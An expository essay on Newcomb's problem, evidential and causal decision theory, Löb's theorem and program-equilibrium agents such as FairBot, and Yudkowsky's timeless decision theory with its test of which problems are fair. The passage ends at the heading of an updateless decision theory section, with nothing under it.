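# Timeless and updateless decision theory when a predictor rewards the decision procedure itself

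## Newcomb's problem and the logic needed to follow the rest, 1955 to 1999

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the result depends partly on its act and partly on facts it may not know. In most problems that decision theorists discuss, the reasoning behind an act does not affect its payoff. A person who carries an umbrella stays dry whatever their reason for carrying it. A smaller group of problems includes a predictor, a being or program that forecasts the agent's choice, or inspects its way of choosing, and sets the payoffs accordingly. These problems raise the question of what an agent should do if its payoff depends on how it decides and not on what it does.

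Timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) date from 2009 and 2010. Both are about decision procedures, the algorithms that turn an agent's situation into an action. Two quite different procedures can produce the same action. Under TDT, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of an abstract computation that it shares with every copy or simulation of itself. Under UDT, it picks the output, or the whole policy, that looks best from the standpoint it had before its observations. Both theories grew out of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from the 1960s. Much of the later work on them also relies on a 1955 theorem of mathematical logic, because the agents in that work are programs that decide by searching for proofs.

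### The two boxes

William Newcomb, a physicist in California, invented the problem. It reached the philosopher Robert Nozick through a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and Nozick published it in 1969. In the version in Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), a player faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. A predictor that has made a thousand correct forecasts has already put $1,000,000 into box B if it expected the player to take only that box, and has left it empty if it expected the player to take both. The predictor has since gone away. The player may now take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

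| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more in either column, so anyone who compares the rows within a column will take both. But nearly everybody ends up in the top left or bottom right cell, and anyone who decides on that basis will take one box.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) turns the second thought into a rule. The agent should choose the act that would be the best news, which means the act *a* with the highest conditional expected utility:

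V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

Suppose that the predictor is right with probability p whichever choice the player makes, and count utility in dollars. Then

V(one box) = p × 1,000,000

V(both) = p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000.

At 99% accuracy, the expected values are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. They are equal at p = 0.5005, so an EDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind even when the predictor is only slightly better than a coin flip. Nozick repeatedly found this calculation in the letters from *Scientific American* readers that he reviewed for Martin Gardner's 1974 column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*.

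Causal decision theory (CDT) replaces the conditional probability with a causal one. The agent should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, gave the rule what became a standard form, which Dorst sets out in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*:

U(a) = Σ P(a □→ o) × D(o).

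Here D(o) is the desirability of outcome o, and "a □→ o" means "if the agent were to do a, o would happen". Other versions use P(o | do(a)) for the causal probability. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett explains this "do" as an intervention, in which one sets the act directly, leaves everything that is not an effect of it unchanged, and works out what follows.

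In Newcomb's problem the content of box B is not an effect of the act. Let q be the player's probability that box B is full. Then

U(one box) = q × 1,000,000

U(both) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = U(one box) + 1,000.

The comparison does not depend on q, so a CDT agent takes both boxes whether it is nearly certain that the opaque box is empty or nearly certain that it is full.

The two rules disagree about what condition the row-by-row argument must meet. A student who does not feel like studying might reason that she will either pass or fail, and that either way she will have had more fun if she did not study. This reasoning is bad because studying affects whether she passes. "Whatever the state of the world, this act is better" is a good argument only if the state is independent of the act, and the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes several kinds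 of independence. Two propositions are probabilistically independent if learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged, and causally independent if neither influences the other. Whether the student passes is not independent of whether she studies in either sense. In Newcomb's problem the state is causally but not probabilistically independent of the act, so whether the argument is good depends on which kind of independence it requires.

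Nozick thought it was the causal kind, and in Gardner's column he argued from a medical case. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died young of a painful inherited disease and would have passed the gene to any child; T did not have it. The gene also makes its carriers more inclined towards scholarly life. The man would somewhat prefer being an academic to being a professional baseball player, but he notices that choosing academia would be evidence that S is his father. So he chooses baseball to avoid dying young. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice changes what he should believe about who his father is, but it doesn't change who his father is.

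Defenders of EDT answer with the "tickle defence". The man can feel the pull towards scholarship before he chooses, and once he has taken that feeling into account, his choice provides no further evidence. But Yudkowsky notes that the defence's proponents believe it also leads an EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If they are right, the defence stops EDT from recommending the baseball career, but the agent also gives up the million.

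Nozick favoured taking both boxes, but he did not regard the medical case as decisive either. He warned that nobody can settle a hard case merely by pointing to a similar easy one, because whatever makes one hard and the other easy may also be a reason to decide them differently.

People have never agreed on whether to take one box or both. Of the first 148 letters to *Scientific American* that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favored taking one box and 37 favored taking both. Another 13 correspondents thought the conditions were impossible or inconsistent, four thought such a predictor could not exist, and five proposed ways to cheat. Professional philosophers lean slightly toward taking both. In a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% took both boxes and 31.2% took one.

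### Does the predictor reward irrationality?

One-boxers can point out that they end up with more money, and two-boxers agree. Nozick observed that the readers who argued for taking both boxes expected to get only $1,000. Several of them were sorry that rational people would do worse than irrational ones, but this did not change their minds.

One of them, the economist William Bamberger, argued that one-boxers compare the average winnings of people who take one box with those of people who take two, when they should compare what a given individual would get from each choice. Nozick replied that the difficulty is in deciding which probabilities to use for that individual. Bamberger's distinction between how a group fares and what one member of it could have had nevertheless appears in most of what two-boxers have written since.

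Gibbard and Harper granted that EDT agents tend to leave the experiment as millionaires, that CDT agents do not, and that both kinds of agent badly want to be millionaires. They took this as a lesson about the experiment, namely that if a good forecaster "rewards predicted irrationality richly, then irrationality will be richly rewarded".

David Lewis, himself a two-boxer, quoted that line in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) and then asked whether one-boxers had to accept it. He wrote that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in the box when they chose. But he showed that one-boxers need not agree that a predictor can always arrange for the irrational to get rich, whatever the right standard of rationality is, because this claim fails for EDT's standard.

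In the proof, the predictor announces that it will leave the million exactly when it foresees the choice that EDT recommends against, whichever that is, and the player believes the announcement. Since $1,000 is a thousandth of a million, EDT recommends taking one box when P(million | one box) exceeds P(million | both) by more than 0.001, and taking both when the difference is smaller.

- Suppose that EDT condemns taking one box. Then the million goes to people who take one box, the first probability is close to 1 and the second close to 0, and EDT favours one box after all.
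- Suppose that EDT condemns taking both. Then the million goes to people who take both, and EDT favours taking both.
- Suppose that the two choices tie. Then EDT condemns neither, the predictor never leaves a million, and the loose $1,000 breaks the tie.

Each supposition contradicts itself, so the announced policy is impossible. A predictor can enrich people who violate EDT only if it doesn't announce its policy, whereas the CDT agent in Newcomb's problem knows the rules beforehand and still loses. Some of Lewis's colleagues objected that an EDT agent who is certain of acting rationally gives one-boxing a probability of zero, so the conditional probabilities in the proof are undefined. Lewis answered that an agent that certain has stopped deliberating. He favored two-boxing but called the whole dispute a standoff.

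His proof covers only predictors that reward a *choice*. We can also imagine, without contradiction, a predictor that looks at which theory the player uses and leaves the million for everyone except EDT agents. An EDT agent who knows this expects no million on either choice, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Yudkowsky describes a predictor like this that hates followers of an arbitrary theory Q, so any theory can be its target.

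The philosopher James Joyce developed the two-boxers' reply more fully in *Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), in a dialogue that Yudkowsky quotes at length. The dialogue uses a variant of the problem without boxes, in which a rich psychologist offers a passer-by a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he paid $1,000,000 into her bank account if he predicted that she would refuse the bill. He has been right about 199 people out of 200. Rachel, a causal decision theorist, takes the bill, while Irene refuses hers and has the $1,000,000.

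Irene asks why Rachel is not rich. Rachel replies that she is not the kind of person the psychologist expects to refuse the money, that she knew this, and that $1,000 was therefore the most she could get. When Irene asks whether she wishes she were the refusing type, Joyce has Rachel agree that it would have been better for her. In Joyce's account, Rachel is not admitting a mistake, because she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". Irene could choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while Rachel could choose only between nothing and $1,000.

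The reply is consistent as long as Rachel's type is a fixed background fact about her, like the baseball player's gene. Yudkowsky objects that this is a very odd background fact. Rachel wishes only to be someone who refuses the bill, not to have other genes, another upbringing or even some particular other way of thinking, and whether to refuse the bill is what she is deciding. TDT starts from this objection. In the 2020s, philosophers were still arguing about what the winnings prove.

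### The coin flip

In the first footnote of the 1969 paper, Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves box B empty if it foresees that the player will choose at random, for instance by flipping a coin. Gardner's column includes this clause in the statement of the problem, but the usual retellings leave it out.

Two players can both take only box B and receive payoffs that differ by $1,000,000 because of how they chose. The first player thinks about it, decides to take one box, and receives $1,000,000. The second flips a coin, which lands heads for one box, and receives nothing. Had it landed tails, he would have taken both boxes and received $1,000, so his procedure is worth $500 on average.

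Yudkowsky concludes that Nozick's original predictor responds to the algorithm behind the decision as well as the decision itself. On a milder reading, flipping a coin is a third option for which the predictor pays badly, but even then the player's final choice of boxes does not determine the payoff. Yudkowsky removes the clause about coin flips by assuming that the predictor can forecast them too, as does Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in an online encyclopedia. This change makes the puzzle what Yudkowsky calls a decision-determined problem, in which the agent affects the payoff only through the choices it makes or will make.

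### Agents as programs

Nozick's predictor wants to know only one thing about the player's procedure, which is whether there is a coin in it. Sharper questions about procedures need a sharper description of one, and the natural candidate is a computer program. The world can be a program as well. Here is Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor:

```
world():
    if agent() = "one box" then B := 1,000,000 else B := 0
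    if agent() = "one box" then return B
    return B + 1,000
```

The world program runs the agent twice, first to predict its choice and then to get the choice itself. The same code gives the same output both times, so the prediction is always right. A programmer would restore the rule in Nozick's footnote by adding a line that searches the text of `agent` for a call to a random-number generator and empties the box if it finds one. That line examines the agent's code, while the other lines use only its output.

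An agent may also need to reason about its own code, and it is not obvious how a program can contain a complete description of itself. A program that simply included its own text would have to include the included text as well, and so on without end. The way round this is "quining". The program holds a template with a gap and fills the gap with the template. English has small examples, such as this instruction:

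> Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Someone who obeys a quining instruction writes out the instruction itself. Arbital's *Modal combat* says quining means that "we can always treat our own code as data".

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) discuss a simple agent that depends on the trick. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Here the players are programs that can read each other's code. The agent, called CliqueBot, cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it, and it cooperates with exact copies of itself, but it defects against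 a copy with an added comment. To recognise a partner whose code is written differently, an agent has to reason about what the other program will do, which in this literature means proving it.

### Proof, soundness and Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the whole numbers. It has axioms for zero, "plus one", addition, multiplication and induction. PA can also express claims about other things, such as programs, by encoding them as numbers. A finished run of a program is a finite list of steps, which a single number can encode. The statement "`agent()` returns 'one box'" then becomes the arithmetical claim that a number with certain properties exists. If the agent does return "one box", PA proves it, because the record of the run contains all the information needed for a proof.

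Proofs are finite lists too, so "PA proves S" is another claim about numbers. PA can express this claim, usually written □S. For example, PA proves 2 + 2 = 4, so it also proves □(2 + 2 = 4).

A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. An agent that acts on proofs needs a sound theory, and logicians take PA to be sound. FairBot, another program in the paper by Barasz and colleagues, cooperates exactly when it finds a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it. Because PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a defector. If we added to PA the false axiom that a certain defector cooperates, FairBot would find a one-line proof, cooperate with that defector, and lose the game.

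PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, but some truths have no proof in PA. Gödel's example is a sentence G that amounts to "PA does not prove this sentence". If PA proved G, G would be false, which soundness rules out. So PA does not prove G, and G is therefore true.

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite kind of sentence, one that asserts its own provability. Nothing seems to decide the matter. If such a sentence is provable it is true, and if it is unprovable it is false, and both possibilities look stable. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, proved that it is always provable. His theorem, in the more general form that the journal's referee suggested, is this:

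> If PA proves "if S is provable, then S" (□S → S), then PA proves S.

Since PA is sound, □S → S is true for every sentence S, but PA proves it only for those S that it can prove anyway. For example, if PA could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1. That conditional states that PA is consistent, so a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. An agent that reasons in PA likewise cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

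The short proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* uses three facts about □. First, if PA proves A, then PA proves □A. Second, PA proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B. Third, PA proves □A → □□A. Now assume that PA proves □S → S.

1. By quining (for formulas, logicians speak of the diagonal lemma) there is a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to □L → S. In words, L is the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then S".
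2. PA proves L → (□L → S). By the first two facts, PA also proves □L → (□□L → □S).
3. By the third fact, PA proves □L → □□L. Together with step 2 this gives □L → □S.
4. The assumption was □S → S. So PA proves □L → S.
5. But □L → S is equivalent to L, so PA has just proved L. By the first fact it proves □L.
6. From □L and step 4, PA proves S.

Löb pointed out that the same method produces a paradox in ordinary language. The paradox uses the sentence "if this sentence is true, then so is A", where A can be any claim. If the sentence is true, then A follows. That conditional is what the sentence asserts, so the sentence is true, and therefore A is true. Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* uses this argument to derive "I am Santa Claus". The paradox does not arise in PA because L is about provability rather than truth. Getting from "S is provable" to S requires an extra premise, which is the assumption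 introduced at step 4.

Löb's theorem implies that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, so it might seem that both could also defect because neither finds a proof. To see why they cooperate, let S be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". From FairBot's code, PA can prove that if S is provable, then S is true, which is written □S → S. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves S, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

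Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result. Barasz and colleagues extended it to FairBots whose texts differ, even in programming language, a case in which CliqueBot fails. A FairBot that checks only proofs up to some length N also cooperates with its copy, provided N is large enough. Barasz and colleagues describe the game as analogous to Newcomb's problem. Here each player is in effect the other's predictor, and each cooperates because it finds a proof that the other will cooperate.

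## Timeless decision theory and the test of a fair problem, 2009 to 2010

FairBot cooperates with its copy because the two programs carry out the same reasoning and so must reach the same result. Timeless decision theory applies this idea to agents in general. An agent following a procedure is running a computation, and anything that runs the same computation, or predicts it reliably, will get a matching result. Yudkowsky first presented the theory as a list of starting ideas in a forum post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), and argued for it at length in the 2010 manuscript. In the post's shortest version of the theory, an agent should treat its choice as fixing the result of its computation wherever that computation is run.

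### One sum on two calculators

The theory needs a way to represent a link between two things that do not affect each other. Yudkowsky illustrates such a link with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both set to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has checked every transistor in both machines but has not worked out the product. A reliable source tells her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she gives each a probability of 50%. No signal can pass between the calculators in time for one to affect the other. She should still give a probability of 50%, not 25%, to both screens showing 669,186, because both will show the same number.

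An ordinary causal diagram gets this wrong. In the diagrams that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, each variable is a node, arrows run from causes to effects, and each node's value depends on its direct causes and an independent random factor. Once the observer knows the full physical state of both calculators, no common cause remains to connect the screens, so the diagram implies that they are independent. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each screen. The node represents the observer's ignorance of that result rather than a physical cause. This ignorance behaves like ignorance of a common cause, since seeing one screen tells her what is on the other.

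### How TDT decides

A TDT agent treats its own decision as the observer treats the multiplication. The procedure has six steps.

1. Draw a causal diagram of the situation, including the process by which the agent reaches its decision.
2. Add a node for the output of the computation that the agent is now carrying out.
3. Draw arrows from that node to everything that depends on the output, such as the agent's own act, the acts of its copies, and the forecasts of anyone who predicts it well.
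4. Fill in what the agent knows about its own starting state. Genes or upbringing may have influenced which computation it runs, and this step accounts for them.
5. For each available act a, suppose that the output is a, follow the arrows, and work out the expected utility.
6. Do the act with the highest expected utility.

As a formula, leaving the background knowledge implicit:

T(a) = Σ P(this computation outputs a □→ o) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

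This is CDT's formula, except that a TDT agent supposes a different output from the computation rather than a different physical act. Quining lets the words "this computation" refer to the calculation in which they occur.

To apply the procedure to Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky imagines Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer that allows exact copying. At 7 a.m. the predictor copies Andy and his surroundings and runs the copy, which hears the same announcement Andy will hear. If the copy takes only box B, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the real box B. Andy chooses at 8 a.m. In the diagram, arrows run from the output node to the copy's choice and to Andy's choice, and from the copy's choice to box B.

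- Suppose that the output is "one box". Then the copy takes one box, box B is full, and Andy gets $1,000,000.
- Suppose that the output is "both". Then the copy takes both, box B is empty, and Andy gets $1,000.

So Andy takes one box. If he followed CDT, he would imagine changing only his 8 a.m. act while the copy's choice stayed the same, and taking both boxes would look $1,000 better.

The predictor does not need an exact copy of Andy, because it can take shortcuts. As a schoolboy, for example, Gauss is supposed to have summed the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one, and he got 5,050, the same result as the slow method. If the predictor sometimes errs, the arrow from Andy's output to its forecast has an error rate. At 90% accuracy, T(one box) is $900,000 and T(both) is $101,000.

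EDT gives the same two figures, so Newcomb's problem does not separate it from TDT, but a problem that Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda does. Each subject in a trial drinks one of two sodas, assigned at random in equal numbers. The Chocolate Soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the Vanilla Soda creates one for vanilla. Each subject then picks an ice cream. Everyone who drank the Chocolate Soda receives $1,000,000, and anyone who picks vanilla ice cream gets an extra $1,000. In earlier trials, 90% of those who picked each flavor had drunk the matching soda.

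An EDT agent calculates an expected $900,000 for chocolate and $101,000 for vanilla, the same figures as in Newcomb's problem, so it eats chocolate. In the TDT agent's diagram, no arrow runs from the agent's output to the soda, so the chance that it drank the Chocolate Soda stays at 50% whatever it picks. Chocolate is therefore worth $500,000 and vanilla $501,000, and the agent eats vanilla, as a CDT agent would.

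Yudkowsky tried both problems on four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box, and all three chose vanilla, one after briefly reconsidering. A sample of four proves very little, but it shows that someone can take one box without reasoning as EDT does.

### What the agent imagines

Yudkowsky has two main arguments for supposing a different output instead of a different act. One is that the CDT agent imagines something it can see is impossible: if Andy took one box while his exact copy took both, the same computation would have given two results. Yudkowsky grants that a TDT agent also imagines impossible things, since its computation has only one actual output and every other output it considers is a contradiction. But he says the TDT agent does not yet know which outputs are impossible.

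His other argument concerns a CDT agent called Bob, who watches a thousand rounds and easily infers what is in box B from what each player does. When Bob's own turn comes, he ignores this connection between the player's choice and the box's contents, which can cost him money. Suppose that box B was full in 63 of the last 100 rounds, and that Bob takes 63% as the probability that it is full in his own round. A third button takes both boxes and also stakes $100 on a bet that returns $500 if box B is full. Bob expects to gain 0.63 × 500 − 100 = $215 from the bet, so he presses the button. The predictor foresaw this and left the box empty, so Bob ends up with $900. He could have avoided the bet by predicting his own choice first, but he would have had to use the same connection that he ignores when he compares his options.

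Many readers will feel that none of this matters, because the box is already full or empty. Martin Gardner sharpened the point with a version in which box B holds a slip of paper bearing a large number. The player wins the million if the number is prime, and the predictor has written a prime only if it expects the player to take one box. Nobody can make a composite number prime by an act of will. Yudkowsky agrees, and adds that a deterministic agent cannot change its own decision either, because there is only one decision that it will ever make. He proposes to stop talking of decisions as *changing* outcomes and to say that they *determine* them. A two-boxer can accept the new vocabulary and still insist that determining something through a shared computation is no reason to act. The argument about Bob puts some pressure on that position, but I doubt that it refutes it. (A CDT agent who knows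 itself well never takes the bet.)

Step 3 of the theory has a more technical weakness. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* states that it has no complete account of how to draw arrows between computations that correlate imperfectly or that reason about each other without simulating each other. Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) gives an example of how this can go wrong. Both boxes are transparent. The predictor has a module D that works out whether the agent will take one box, and a module E that works out whether some very remote digit of pi is zero, which the agent thinks is 10% likely. The predictor puts in the million if exactly one of these is true.

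An agent that sees the million can infer that the digit is zero if it takes both boxes and nonzero if it takes one. If such an inference is enough to justify an arrow in the diagram, the agent will treat a digit of pi as something it controls, and will take both boxes if it has a strong enough desire for the digit to be zero. Yudkowsky suggested drawing the contents of the box as a physical effect of both modules, so that supposing a different choice changes the contents but not the digit. He admitted that the rule looked a bit ad hoc. TDT gives a definite answer once somebody has drawn the right diagram, but in 2010 nobody had a general method for drawing it.

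### Wishing for a different procedure

The TDT agent gets the million in Newcomb's problem, but two-boxers had long denied that this shows anything about rationality. Yudkowsky responded by asking which decision algorithm CDT agents would want to have. He calls a decision algorithm *reflectively inconsistent* if an agent that uses it wishes it had a different one.

Suppose a CDT agent knows at 6 a.m. that the predictor will examine it at 7. It can leave its code alone or add an exception that says "in Newcomb's problem, take only box B". Because the predictor has not yet examined it, its choice affects what goes into box B. It will get $1,000 if it leaves its code alone and $1,000,000 if it adds the exception. By CDT's own rule, it should add the exception, and should be willing to pay up to $999,000 to do so. At 7:01, the same rule gives it no reason to add the exception, because the change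 can no longer affect box B. Joyce's Rachel, who wishes she were the type to refuse the extra $1,000, is in the same position as the agent at 7:01.

CDT agents will also pay to avoid learning relevant facts. Suppose that in 10% of rounds the predictor waits, watches the choice, and only then fills box B. A CDT agent who does not know which kind of round this is will take one box, because there is a 10% chance that doing so brings about $1,000,000. The predictor foresees this in the other rounds, so the agent always gets the million. If the agent lets a friend tell it which kind of round it is, it will take both boxes in the 90% of rounds where the predictor moves first, and its expected winnings will fall to 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $100,900. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $899,100 not to be told.

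An agent can easily avoid reflective inconsistency by valuing its own decision theory above any possible prize. Yudkowsky calls such an agent only trivially consistent. He directs his argument at CDT agents that just want the money.

Yudkowsky uses the *Alphabetical Box* to show that an agent can wish it had a different algorithm even when nothing is wrong with its own. A superintelligence offers a parent a choice between box A, which holds $1,000, and box B, which holds $2,000. It will kill the parent's three-year-old daughter unless the parent decides by picking whichever box comes first alphabetically. It can monitor thoughts, so taking box A to save her would not meet the condition. A human parent might be unable to comply. A program with access to its own code could add a rule to pick the alphabetically first box, without calculating any consequences, for one hour of one day.

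Any expected-utility maximiser who loves the child will want to make this change, so maximising expected utility is reflectively inconsistent here. Yudkowsky does not regard that as a fault. The superintelligence chose one algorithm to reward and could have chosen any other, and alphabetizers do well only where someone has arranged things to suit them. If anything, he would think less of a maximiser that refused to rewrite itself with so much at stake.

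So reflective inconsistency counts against an algorithm only on some problems, which Yudkowsky calls "fair", and he needs to say which problems these are. His opening definition doesn't help, because it makes a problem fair if he would count an agent's doing worse than others on it against the agent's rationality, and that is the point in dispute. His substantive proposal limits what the problem's mechanism may depend on.

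### Actions, decisions and algorithms

By the mechanism of a problem Yudkowsky means the method for computing what each agent ends up with. He distinguishes three properties.

- A problem is *action-determined* if its mechanism mentions nothing about the agent except acts that the agent has already performed.
- It is *decision-determined* if its mechanism mentions nothing about the agent except its *decision-type*. This is the sort of choice the agent makes at some decision that it really does face, earlier or later in the problem.
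- It is *algorithm-invariant* if agents who make the same decision receive the same payoff, whichever algorithm produced the decision.

Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, because a mechanism that refers to a past act could refer instead to the sort of choice the agent makes at that point. Every decision-determined problem is algorithm-invariant. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, because it refers to the player's decision-type at 7 a.m., when the predictor fills the box and the player has not yet acted. It refers to the decision-type again at 8 a.m., when the player chooses.

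Why talk about mechanisms, when one could simply check whether agents who chose alike were paid alike? Yudkowsky answers with two vaccines. Nearly everyone on record chose vaccine A and was ill for a week. A few people chose vaccine B, and all of them were ill for a month. Equal choices have always had equal results, and A looks like the sensible choice. But there are two genotypes:

| | Vaccine A | Vaccine B |
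|---|---|---|
| Genotype GA | a week | a month |
| Genotype GB | a week | a day |

By coincidence, everybody who ever tried B had genotype GA. If people know all this, taking A is foolish for those with genotype GB but right for those with GA, although both groups make the same choice and are ill for a week. Because the mechanism depends on genotype, the problem was never decision-determined, even though past outcomes seemed to depend only on the choice.

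A problem can also be decision-determined even when agents who make the same decision receive different amounts. If the predictor fills box B with 90% probability for one-boxers, one of them may find it full and another may find it empty, but both faced the same lottery.

Yudkowsky constructs an agent called Gloria to show what decision-determined problems require. Gloria knows the mechanism of such a problem, calculates the expected payoff of each decision-type, and makes the decision whose type has the highest expected payoff. No agent can do better than Gloria on these problems, and she never wishes she had a different algorithm. Likewise, no agent can do better than a CDT agent on action-determined problems. A TDT agent is supposed to agree with CDT on action-determined problems and with Gloria on decision-determined problems it fully understands, and also to handle cases where Gloria's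 method gives no answer.

### A predictor that reads the code

In one of Yudkowsky's problems, a predictor that hates followers of a theory Q inspects the agent at 7 a.m. It leaves box B empty if the agent follows Q and otherwise puts in a million dollars, whatever the agent later chooses. This problem and the Alphabetical Box both fail the fairness test because their payoffs depend on how the agent decides.

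Suppose that TDT is the hated theory. What should a TDT agent do? It depends on what its present computation can still settle.

If the predictor has already read the code, no arrow runs from the agent's output to box B. Let h be the agent's probability that the predictor made a mistake and filled the box anyway. Then

T(one box) = h × 1,000,000

T(both) = h × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

The TDT agent takes both boxes. With h = 0 it gets $1,000, while a CDT agent who makes the same choice gets $1,001,000. If the TDT agent took only one box, as it usually does, it would get nothing. TDT therefore doesn't recommend taking one box whenever a predictor is involved.

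At 6 a.m., however, the agent can still rewrite itself. If it turns itself into a CDT agent at a cost of c dollars, the predictor will not penalize it, and the new agent will take both boxes for a total of $1,001,000 − c. If it stays as it is, it will get $1,000. It should therefore rewrite itself if c is less than $1,000,000. If the rewrite costs $50,000 and the agent is unsure whether the inspection has already happened, it should still rewrite itself as long as there is more than a 5% chance that the inspection is yet to come.

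The programming may be the smaller part of the cost of switching to CDT. A CDT agent that later meets an ordinary Newcomb's problem, with no warning and no chance to change back, does $999,000 worse than a TDT agent. An agent that is certain to meet one such problem should count the full cost, including the programming, as $1,049,000 and remain a TDT agent. A patch that applies for only one hour, like the one in the Alphabetical Box, avoids the later loss, provided the predictor accepts that an agent with the patch is no longer a TDT agent.

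If the payoff depends only on the decision, the problem is Newcomb's original one without the coin clause. The TDT agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000, whereas taking both would get it $1,000. It would pay nothing to be rewritten, because it already makes the choice that the CDT agent would have paid up to $999,000 to be rewritten to make.

Yudkowsky's milder version of the Alphabetical Box falls between these cases because the predictor rewards an algorithm, but the agent can decide which algorithm it will have. Opaque box A contains $1,000,000 if the predictor believes that the agent *will* choose by alphabetizing; let box B again hold $2,000. If the agent can rewrite itself at 7:30, after the forecast, a CDT agent will see no point in doing so, because the contents of box A are already fixed. A TDT agent will reason that a good forecaster has foreseen whether its present computation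 outputs "rewrite", and that the rewrite is therefore worth $998,000.

### Is "fair" an independent standard?

The definition of a decision-determined problem does not mention TDT or any other theory, and it gives TDT agents no special protection. It also matches the normal practice of decision theorists, who label the rows of a payoff table with acts. A table that listed theories in its rows and assigned $1,000,000 to the favoured one would not persuade anyone to accept that theory.

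But a two-boxer can also restrict which problems count as fair. Yudkowsky himself finds "a scent of justice" in holding agents to account only for acts they have actually performed. If only action-determined problems are fair, Newcomb's problem is unfair and CDT's losses on it don't count against the theory. Each theory is flawless on the class of problems that fits it, so the choice of class settles the dispute before any payoffs are compared.

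Yudkowsky prefers the wider class partly because an agent that takes predictions into account loses nothing on problems that contain none. He also argues that problems involving prediction come up in ordinary life, using a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is stranded in the desert, and the only driver around is selfish. The rescue would cost the driver $20 in food and petrol, and the traveller promises him $100 on reaching home. The driver is a good judge of faces and will help only if the chance of payment is above 20%. A CDT agent would have no reason to pay once safely home, and the driver can see this and leaves. A TDT agent would pay, so it gets the lift. The driver helps the TDT agent because he expects to be paid, not because he wants to reward irrationality.

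This is a good argument against dismissing predictors as unrealistic, but it proves more than Yudkowsky needs. He concedes that Parfit's case is not strictly decision-determined. Some people may blush more than others because of how they reason, and some sincerely but wrongly believe that they will pay. In real life, people are sometimes treated according to how they think as well as what they will do. If problems involving predictions count as fair because they are realistic, it is hard to see why problems involving these other influences should not.

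There is a better reason to let payoffs depend only on decisions, whether or not one favors TDT. If a problem can single out an algorithm, then for every algorithm there is a predictor that penalizes it, and no algorithm can do best on all problems. But Gloria does best on a decision-determined problem when she has full knowledge of it. Anyone who wants to rank theories by their results therefore has to exclude cases like the predictor that penalizes Q-agents. Later authors turned this idea into a formal definition.

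That still leaves open whether results are the right thing to rank by. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a review of a later theory by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Schwarz identifies their key premise as the claim that a pattern of behaviour is rational to the extent that it is good for the agent. Schwarz thinks it is rational to take both boxes even in a version of Newcomb's problem where the player can see the million, though he grants that most people who take both leave with $1,000. He can accept all of Yudkowsky's definitions and still deny that losing on a decision-determined problem is irrational. Yudkowsky himself claims only that CDT is reflectively inconsistent on a class of problems that includes some real ones, not that he has proved it irrational.

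Wei Dai, who had already proposed updateless decision theory, challenged the definition more directly in a comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Omega has two TDT programs and asks you to submit a third. Each program will play one Prisoner's Dilemma against one of the others, without being told which. Each player scores 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 6 and its opponent 0. Omega's programs can read your program's code. If you submit a CDT program, each of them calculates that cooperating would score 5 against its twin and 0 against yours, an average of 2.5, whereas defecting would score 1. So they cooperate, your program defects, and it scores 6. A TDT program in its place would cooperate and score 5, so even a TDT agent should submit a CDT program.

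Yudkowsky replied that the example was outside the class of problems his claims covered. By his definition he was right, because the opposing programs respond to how your program's choice depends on theirs, and not only to the choice itself. But nobody in Dai's example is prejudiced against TDT or has rigged the payoffs in favour of CDT. The opponents read the program's code and chose the response that gave them the best outcome they could get. Yudkowsky introduced his definition to exclude prejudiced superintelligences, but it also excludes some ordinary games between programs that can read each other's code.

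## Updateless decision theory and agents that decide by proof, 2009 to 2012

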